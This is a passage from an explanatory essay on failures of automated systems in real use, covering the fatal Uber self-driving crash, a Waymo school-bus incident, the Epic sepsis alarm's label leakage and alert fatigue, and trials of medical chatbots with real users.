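Volvo simulated the crash with its own braking system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, and the car missed her in 17 simulations. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo's system reacted only slightly before Uber's software recognised the emergency, but it could brake much harder.

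Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the top speed for which Volvo designed the pedestrian function. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded only that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, but it seems fair to infer that Volvo's automatic braking would probably have saved Herzberg's life. Keeping it on while Uber's system drove would have taken some engineering, which Uber and Volvo completed before testing resumed that December.

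### The operator and the empty seat beside her

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. An inward-facing camera showed that she was looking down towards where she had put the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that the streetlights lit her route well enough, although the road looks very dark in the car's video. This is the clearest case in which investigators found that changing one element would probably have changed the outcome.

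It is harder to say why she wasn't watching. Safety researchers use the term *automation complacency* for the poor monitoring that tends to develop when people supervise a machine that rarely fails. The NTSB cites studies of air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants, and concludes that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring. The rarer the failures, the worse people are at noticing them. This operator had completed the same route 73 times with the computer driving. The invented pharmacist who read less closely as the drafts improved therefore has real counterparts, although the size of the effect will differ from job to job.

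The NTSB describes the operator's distraction both as deliberate and as a typical effect of complacency. Complacency does not fully explain it, because choosing to watch a television show at work goes well beyond a lapse of attention, and she knew that Uber banned phones. But other operators also broke the rule. Uber caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it seldom checked the video unless somebody had reported a problem, so it should have expected operators to break the rule again.

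Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one behind the wheel and one recording unusual events on a laptop. It then installed a tablet that made recording easier, gave both jobs to the driver and used the spare staff to run more cars. The NTSB found that this removed a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do, but it did not find that a second person would have prevented the crash. A second person looking at a laptop might well have missed Herzberg too, but would probably still have prevented her death, mainly because few people would stream a television show for 40 minutes with a colleague sitting next to them.

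### The company and the state

Uber's testing group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also did that job. In control terms, the camera provided feedback about the operator, but managers hardly ever used it. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

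The NTSB found that Uber's poor safety culture helped create the conditions for the operator's distraction. Better management alone might have saved Herzberg, depending on what the managers did. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime and send a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. These cameras would probably have prevented Herzberg's death, because the chime would have sounded many times before the car reached her. But Uber could have hired a safety manager without anybody thinking of this measure.

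Arizona's part in the crash is less direct. The state let companies test automated cars with a person inside without applying for permission or meeting special conditions. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require an application with a plan for managing inattentive operators. Such a rule might have led Uber to introduce better monitoring, or Uber might have submitted a good plan and not followed it, just as it didn't follow its own drug-testing policy. The investigators acknowledge that no comprehensive study has measured whether such state rules make testing safer. There isn't enough evidence to conclude that a change in Arizona's oversight alone would probably have prevented the death.

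### Could better software have been enough?

There is a strong case, based on the same report, that the other elements are a distraction from the software's failure. People often cross roads away from crossings, and a car that cannot cope with this is not fit to drive itself. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Uber later simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. On this view, better software would have saved her even with nobody in the driver's seat, and a simple test with a pedestrian in the middle of the road could have exposed the fault in advance.

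This is largely right about the crash itself. Uber was simulating a case it already knew, but the errors it corrected were real. But the quoted statement about jaywalking is slightly too strong. The NTSB explains elsewhere that the old software could predict such a crossing from a person's movement if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. It never did so with Herzberg, and it also discarded the positions that would have shown where she was going.

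Some of these faults lie outside the model, if "model" means only a trained network. The classifier was presumably a trained network, but the rules that erased Herzberg's past positions and delayed the braking look more like ordinary decisions by engineers, and a test of the classifier alone would not have covered them.

Uber also knew that pedestrians crossed the road away from marked crossings. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for them. The company relied on its operators to handle a situation that its software handled badly. Software under development can be expected to have faults, and the NTSB found that the danger they pose depends on the safeguards around them. Repairing this fault before the crash would have saved Herzberg, but the operator would still have been distracted and the automatic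 braking still disabled when the next fault occurred.

Better software, an attentive operator or active Volvo emergency braking would each probably have been enough to prevent the crash, so it doesn't support the claim that only a change to the whole system could have done so. But looking at the whole system helps explain why all three were missing at once. Uber had weakened the other safeguards while relying more and more on one operator to compensate.

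### Who took the blame

The NTSB gave the probable cause as "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and to monitor the automated system, because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and inadequate measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's safety culture. Two further factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by methamphetamine. The NTSB did not list the software's failure to recognise Herzberg as a separate cause.

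Prosecutors originally charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*.

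The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

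The term fits Vasquez only in part. She had several seconds to act, and she chose to watch a show instead of the road. But she did not choose to work alone, to disable the Volvo's automatic braking or to leave the camera footage unwatched. It is possible to hold Vasquez responsible for watching the show and Uber's managers responsible for their decisions, although some critics worry that examining such decisions spreads responsibility too thin.

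### A school bus in Austin, 2026

Some cars now drive with nobody in the driver's seat, but their companies still employ people to help them remotely. On 12 January 2026, an empty car run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was picking up children. Its software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

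The investigators include the remote assistant's answer among the facts of the incident, so they are examining more than the car. The preliminary report does not discuss Waymo's procedures for its remote staff, and it gives no cause. Even so, two days after its release, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran a story headlined *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). This is the tendency Elish described. The assistant gave the wrong answer, but Waymo had designed a system in which one wrong answer could send a correctly stopped car past a bus full of children.

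The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has concentrated on the software. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to update it. In November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations came after Waymo said the update was complete (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The agency also wants to establish what caused the later incidents, which could lead it to examine the remote staff. School Bus Fleet reported that a Senate investigation has already raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use such staff.

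The safety engineer Philip Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that he expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The report does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. To judge the assistant's mistake, investigators would need to know what the assistant could see, how long the assistant had to answer, and whether Waymo had any check on a wrong reply.

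## Data: a hospital sepsis alarm that drew on clinicians' own orders

In Austin, Waymo's software sent a question to a person and the car acted on the answer. The Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm that hundreds of US hospitals have used, also relied on human judgement, but less visibly. Doctors and nurses entered orders into a patient's record, the model calculated the risk of sepsis partly from those orders, and the alert went back to the staff.

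Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids improve the chance of survival, but staff often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing, so an alarm that detected it before they did could be very valuable.

### From the record to the alert

Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, developed the model on data from three health care organisations and released it in 2018. It is a form of logistic regression, which gives each item in the record a fixed weight and combines the weighted items into a risk score. The items include age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medicines.

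At the University of Michigan's hospital, the software calculated a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes and set off an alert if the score was 6 or more. A hospital committee chose that threshold from Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). In two county emergency departments in Texas, physicians received the alert as a "best practice advisory", a notice in the record software, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024).

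### Two tests at one hospital

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) dates the hospitalisations to between December 2018 and October 2019. The study's main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen hospitalisation with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

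Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. The university's own account, Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, describes this as sorting patients correctly 63 per cent of the time, which is true when the model compares a patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't. The share of sepsis cases that the alarm caught is a different measure, and it was 33 per cent. According to a later review, *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, 83 per cent of patients without sepsis triggered no alert.

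These numbers, combined with the review's figure that 12 per cent of alerts were correct, imply that about 66 of every 1,000 hospitalisations involved sepsis. The alarm would flag 22 of them and miss 44, and it would also flag about 159 patients without sepsis. Nearly one patient in five therefore triggered an alert, and staff had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case.

Epic disputed the study, partly over the choice of alert threshold, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A different threshold would have changed how many cases the alarm caught and how many false alarms it gave, but not the AUC, which covers every threshold. Epic's better defence was about the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told Malcom that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. Epic had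 counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team considered billing codes too imprecise and used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three studies and found a similar AUC of 0.65.

Kamran and colleagues then examined when the model made its good predictions. For each of 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital, 3,766 of which involved sepsis, they used the model's highest score up to a chosen cut-off time. They repeated the calculation with earlier and earlier cut-offs.

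| Predictions counted | AUC | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% |
| Before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 | 6% |
| Before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 5% |

The strong result in the first row includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis. The signs in the last row are orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which clinicians use to judge how ill a patient with a suspected infection is. In that row, the model did no better than chance and flagged only one case in five. The last row matters most for an early alarm because in 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, staff had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

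### How a suspicion came back as a score

Suppose a doctor sees that a patient is feverish and confused, and suspects sepsis. She orders a blood culture and starts an antibiotic. Both are recorded, and the antibiotic is one of the model's inputs. At the next calculation the score passes 6, and the doctor gets an alert that her patient may have sepsis. The alert is correct, and a test on stored records would count it as a success if the patient had not yet met the formal criteria for sepsis, even though the doctor learned nothing new from it.

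Kamran and colleagues call this "label leakage", because information about the answer has leaked into the data the model uses to predict it. Clinicians' judgement also shaped the model's training, because Epic dated the onset of sepsis to when they intervened. In Singh's view, the developers had in effect built a model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

In STPA terms, the alert is partly feedback about the doctor's own actions, though it looks like independent feedback about the patient. If she takes it as a second opinion, she counts her own opinion twice. The pharmacist who compares a draft with a screen fed by the same records has a similar problem. The alarm could help most when staff have overlooked a patient's sepsis, but the leak makes it weakest then, because they haven't placed the sepsis-related orders that would raise the score.

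It is less certain how much of the model's poor performance comes from the leak. Early prediction is hard in any case, because the record contains less. The typical sepsis patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when staff placed the first order suggesting they suspected sepsis, and 79 when the patient met the sepsis criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but none of the clinicians' orders. When they excluded predictions made after that first order, the comparison model's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. By rough subtraction, the difficulty of early prediction explains 0.09 of Epic's 0.15 drop, and the leak might explain the rest. The researchers attribute the drop to both causes and offer the role of antibiotics as a hypothesis.

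An alert that arrives after the first suspicion can still be useful. If a nurse orders a lactate test, an alert might draw a doctor's attention to the patient before the doctor has looked at the result. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that one hospital study found 44 per cent lower odds of death from sepsis after staff began to receive alerts based on Epic's model. They consider that study prone to bias, because it identified patients by billing codes and because staff watching for sepsis may have found more mild cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone. In the Texas emergency departments, the alarm caught only about 15 per cent of cases, with a median warning of zero minutes.

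### Alert fatigue, and an alarm that staff answered

The operator in Tempe rarely had to intervene, whereas hospital staff whose alarm is usually wrong are interrupted too often. People who receive many unhelpful alerts tend to stop responding to them, including the correct ones, which is called *alert fatigue*. According to a 2026 commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The commentary attributes this as much to alert fatigue and the staff's workload as to the model.

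Staff responded far more often to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS issued 31,591 alerts in five hospitals over two years, and that clinicians entered an assessment for 89 per cent of them. They confirmed sepsis in 38 per cent of the alerts they assessed. The comparison is rough, because "acknowledged" and "assessed" are different measures and the hospitals differed, but the gap is large. TREWS also learns from clinicians' behaviour, so using their judgement as data isn't always a mistake. At one of the hospitals, TREWS waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before it alerted anyone, at the request of staff. This gave up some warning time, presumably in exchange for fewer false alarms.

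The best-known study of TREWS, by Roy Adams and colleagues in 2022, covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged. It compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjustment for differences between the groups, prompt confirmation was associated with a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the absolute difference was 1.7 to 5.1 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

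The commentary calls this study a trial, but nobody assigned patients at random to a fast or a slow response. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that patients whose alerts waited more than three hours may have had a smaller or overwhelmed care team, which might lose more patients with or without an alarm. Adams and his colleagues adjusted for as many such factors as they could, but they could adjust only for what was recorded. No adjustment can show how many patients would have died without TREWS, because it had flagged the patients in both groups. The result is good evidence that a prompt response matters, but much weaker evidence about the algorithm.

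A randomised trial can better isolate the alarm's own effect. One in Thailand compared a machine-learning alert with usual care in an emergency department. In the alert group, 68 per cent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60 per cent in the usual-care group. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, the review that describes this trial, found that only 3 of its 11 studies examined treatment or patient outcomes after an alarm went into use.

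### The second version

Epic released a second version of its model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. It predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, which requires both a suspected infection and worsening organ function. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still had the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and has the same lead author as the 2021 test.

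The new version is clearly better than the original. In 2025 two of Wong's co-authors reported that its AUC in one emergency department was 0.90, against 0.77 for the original. In a larger study of 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems, its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version's AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases it caught, its median lead time over that first order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the four systems. This is strong evidence that the new model does more than repeat clinicians' suspicions, although its inputs still include medicines and procedures.

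Dutta and colleagues ran the second version in nine Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing its scores to clinicians. Across 198,494 visits, its AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis. They conclude that performance did not fall significantly when they counted only predictions from before staff recognised sepsis, but their results include a fall to 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate order. A second measure, which depends partly on how common sepsis is, rose in the same comparison. The mix of patients may therefore have changed, so the fall doesn't establish a leak, but the possibility needs closer examination than their conclusion gives it.

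False alarms remain the model's main weakness. Wong and colleagues set the threshold in each health system so that the model caught 60 per cent of cases. At that threshold, 74 to 87 per cent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but wouldn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

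An AUC calculated from each patient's highest score can also make an alarm look more accurate than it is in use, because a nurse sees only the current score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the second version had an AUC of 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction.

The alarm's performance also depends on local practice. The threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so neither could safely have copied the other's setting. The model also needs a blood count to give a reliable score in a patient's first hour. At Michigan, 30 per cent of sepsis patients met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a blood count, compared with 10 per cent at Emory. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw and analyse blood. A faster laboratory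 might help those patients more than a better model would.

### Stored records and the ward

Kamran and colleagues found the leak by comparing only the model's scores with the times of clinicians' orders, without watching anyone work. Epic could have made the same comparison before it sold the model. The low AUC and the many false alarms were also visible in stored records, which suggests that such faults don't appear only in use. But the comparison also required knowing what clinicians do when they suspect sepsis, and when they do it, so it was not an analysis of the model alone.

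A silent run shows more than old records do, because the model has to work with data as the hospital delivers it, including late blood counts. It still can't show whether staff will respond to an alert or treat patients sooner. Kamran and colleagues cite a study of the original model in which patients got antibiotics no earlier when staff had the alarm. Researchers can count false alarms from records, but how many the staff will tolerate depends on the ward.

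Once staff can see the alerts, the records become harder to trust. The usual way of identifying Sepsis-3 from records counts an infection only if the patient had both a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order them. The alarm could then help create the evidence that it was right. Wong and colleagues think this had little effect on their results, because sepsis rates stayed steady and all four health systems had already used the original alarm.

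They also acknowledge that their definition leaves out patients with sepsis whom nobody tested and treated for infection. An early alarm would matter most for these patients, and to find them, doctors would have to review cases in which nobody had ordered anything.

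## Users: medical chatbots tested alone and with people

Unlike the sepsis alarm, which took its data from hospital records, a chatbot that someone consults at home has only what that person types. Its advice helps only if the person understands it and acts on it. Many tests of medical chatbots measure neither how well people describe their symptoms nor how they use the advice, because the tester writes out the symptoms in full and grades the model's answer directly.

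*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers LLMs gave alone with the answers people gave after using them. The University of Oxford led the randomised trial, and *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026.

### Ten invented illnesses

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The scenarios contained irrelevant details, so participants had to pick out what mattered.

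The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each of them to one of three chatbots or a control group. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and the Command R+ chatbot could search the internet. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants worked through up to two scenarios each, chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers also put the same scenarios and questions directly to the models.

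| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, compared with an average of 94.9 per cent for the models alone. They chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent of cases, compared with 56.3 per cent for the models alone.

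The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47 per cent of the control group did.

The scoring probably exaggerates the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so listing more conditions made a correct score more likely. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model can easily name more. The level of care is a fairer comparison because each answer had to give exactly one. The average gap on that measure was at least 12 points, though Llama 3's gap could have been due to chance. The models alone chose the right level of care only 56 per cent of the time, which is also poor, and a test without users was enough to show this.

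### What went missing in each direction

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they were given the full scenario. They mentioned one in about 69% of conversations with participants, and participants included one in less than 35% of their final answers. Accuracy therefore fell both before and after the model gave its advice.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In KIOS's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), Bean explains that people don't know what to tell the model,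 whereas doctors are trained to ask about symptoms a patient might not think to mention.

In the best-known example, two participants given the scenario about bleeding on the brain both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model sent one of them to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues describe this as opposite advice in response to very similar messages. But only the participant who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding. The other participant left this out, and the model gave reassuring advice without asking about it, though a developer could train a model to ask.

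The models also made errors. In two of the 30 conversations, a model first gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. In another conversation, a model gave both part of a US telephone number and the Australian emergency number, although the participants were in Britain.

Participants had trouble telling the models' good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 per cent of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants put in their final answers, 39 per cent were correct, only slightly more than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Even when a model had mentioned a relevant condition, about half or more of the final answers left it out. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others handled the chatbot well, including one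 who noticed that it had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone and steered it to the right answer.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often cite medical exam scores as evidence that a model is ready for health questions. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a standard set based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above the pass mark of about 60 per cent. In several cases a model scored over 80 per cent on a topic where fewer than 20 per cent of its users gave a correct answer. The exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the same topic. However, the comparison covered only ten topics, one with just six questions, so it could easily have missed a weak relationship.

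An exam question already contains the findings a doctor would need, and a multiple-choice question lists the possible answers too. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient first says and a written-up case like this. Doctors close the gap by taking a history. In a classic study the paper cites, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the final one for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

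The models' score of 94.9 per cent also depended on doctors, who had selected and written down the symptoms before the models received them. Somebody at home with a headache has to decide which symptoms to report without a doctor's help.

Researchers can also test a chatbot without recruiting people by having a second model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, giving it a scenario and telling it to behave like a patient with no medical knowledge. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3 per cent of the time, both better than the human participants. Their results also varied far less than people's did. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Their scores only weakly predicted which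 scenarios people would find hard when choosing a level of care, and did not predict which they would find hard when naming conditions.

One likely reason is that a simulated patient repeats the scenario's details more reliably than a person who has skimmed it. The researchers tried only one kind of simulation, so a better one might predict people's results, but checking this would still require a comparison with real users.

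### Have newer models closed the gap?

The three models are now old. According to CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had retired the version in the trial and that, based on internal data, its current models were significantly better at health questions. Bean and colleagues also expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but think it is unclear whether users would benefit.

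No published study appears to have repeated the human-user trial with the leading models of 2026. The closest may be *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial by Huazhong University of Science and Technology that ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists as completed. It gave laypeople either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine, and also planned to compare them with the model alone and with doctors.

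*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested whether 32 models would ask for what they needed when they had to request clinical information one item at a time. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1 per cent overall, and the worst, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 40.2 per cent. More recent models tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.51, which is progress on a skill that the chatbots in the Oxford trial often lacked. But requesting a test result from a prepared case is easier than asking a worried person to describe a pain.

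*CARE-Bench* (2026) revealed each patient's information in stages and scored the advice after each stage. Models often recommended non-urgent care before they had enough information, and they also often recommended it to patients who needed urgent care. GPT-4o gave the same kind of premature reassurance to the participant it told to lie down in a dark room.

Written cases have their own problems as evidence. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 cases written by clinicians to test the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 per cent of emergencies, although it recognised classic ones such as strokes. According to KIOS, OpenAI objected that the test did not represent how people use ChatGPT. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*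 (2026) gives this objection some support. Across five newer models, the average triage score rose from 63.6 to 70.1 per cent when the researchers replaced an exam-style format with messages written like a patient's. But those messages did not come from patients either, so the study cannot show what real patients would leave out.

Researchers also cannot settle the question by giving old conversations to new models. In *SymptomAI* (2026), a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 Flash interviewed real people about their symptoms. The researchers later gave the transcripts to newer Gemini models and compared their diagnoses. They acknowledge that this comparison could not show how the newer models would have conducted the interviews. For example, a newer model might have asked a better question, such as whether a headache began suddenly, that the old transcript would not contain.

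Newer models are therefore better at some of what a medical chatbot has to do, but we don't yet know whether people get better answers with them. Even a successful replication of the trial would have limits, because its participants were acting out invented illnesses. A person who is really ill can feel where the pain is and may describe it more carefully, but may also be too frightened to describe it well.

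### GPT-4o in Nairobi's clinics

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) had a better result in Kenya with GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford trial. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, they studied a tool called AI Consult at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, treat most patients there. AI Consult checks the clinician's notes during a visit.

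Each time the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the model the notes so far in a prompt that includes local treatment guidelines. The model returns a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red warning for a serious one. The clinician may ignore a yellow bell and must acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but still makes every decision.

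Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. The study's abstract reports 39,849 visits, though the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

The main results come from the period after 1 March, when Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made each kind of error than those without it.

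| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the main period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

These are relative reductions. The study's other figures imply that the physicians found diagnostic errors in about 35 per cent of visits without the tool and 29 per cent with it, and treatment errors in about 57 per cent without it and 49 per cent with it. The improvement is large for a single change to a clinic's software, but many errors remained.

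Much of Penda's work went into the interface. In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60 per cent of visits. Penda then tried running the check automatically when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. An early design showed nothing when there was no problem, which left clinicians waiting in case a warning was coming, so Penda added the green tick. It also raised the threshold for some red warnings to avoid the alert fatigue seen with hospital alarms.

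Clinicians also needed persuading. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. At first, it was 35 to 40 per cent in both groups, though only one group could see the warnings. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians and showed each clinician how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent among the others.

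Korom and colleagues take the weaker results of the first month as evidence that this encouragement mattered. That is plausible, but Penda did not randomly assign the coaching. During the first month, engineers also fixed delays that had made the advice arrive too late, and clinicians became more familiar with the tool. The study cannot separate these effects, but none of them came from a better model. Penda had chosen a fast model over slower ones that reason at greater length.

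OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Several of the authors work at OpenAI, and others work for Penda. Random assignment and blind rating make it harder for these interests to affect the result, but an independent replication would still be valuable.

The physicians rated written records, and the tool prompted clinicians to complete their notes, so some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may reflect better notes more than better care. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and Penda had answers from fewer than 40 per cent of patients.

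The two studies differ in too many ways to show exactly why GPT-4o helped in Nairobi and not in Oxford's trial. In Nairobi, the clinicians had examined the patient and knew what to write down, software controlled when the model ran, and the task was to catch errors in an existing plan. The user's training seems likely to matter. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, those given a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without one.

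### Pairs compared with their better half

Korom and colleagues compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not. They did not test GPT-4o alone, so the clinician and model together may have done better or worse than the model would have by itself. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares human-AI pairs with humans alone and with AI alone, across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports the results as Hedges' *g*, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A positive number means the pair did better.

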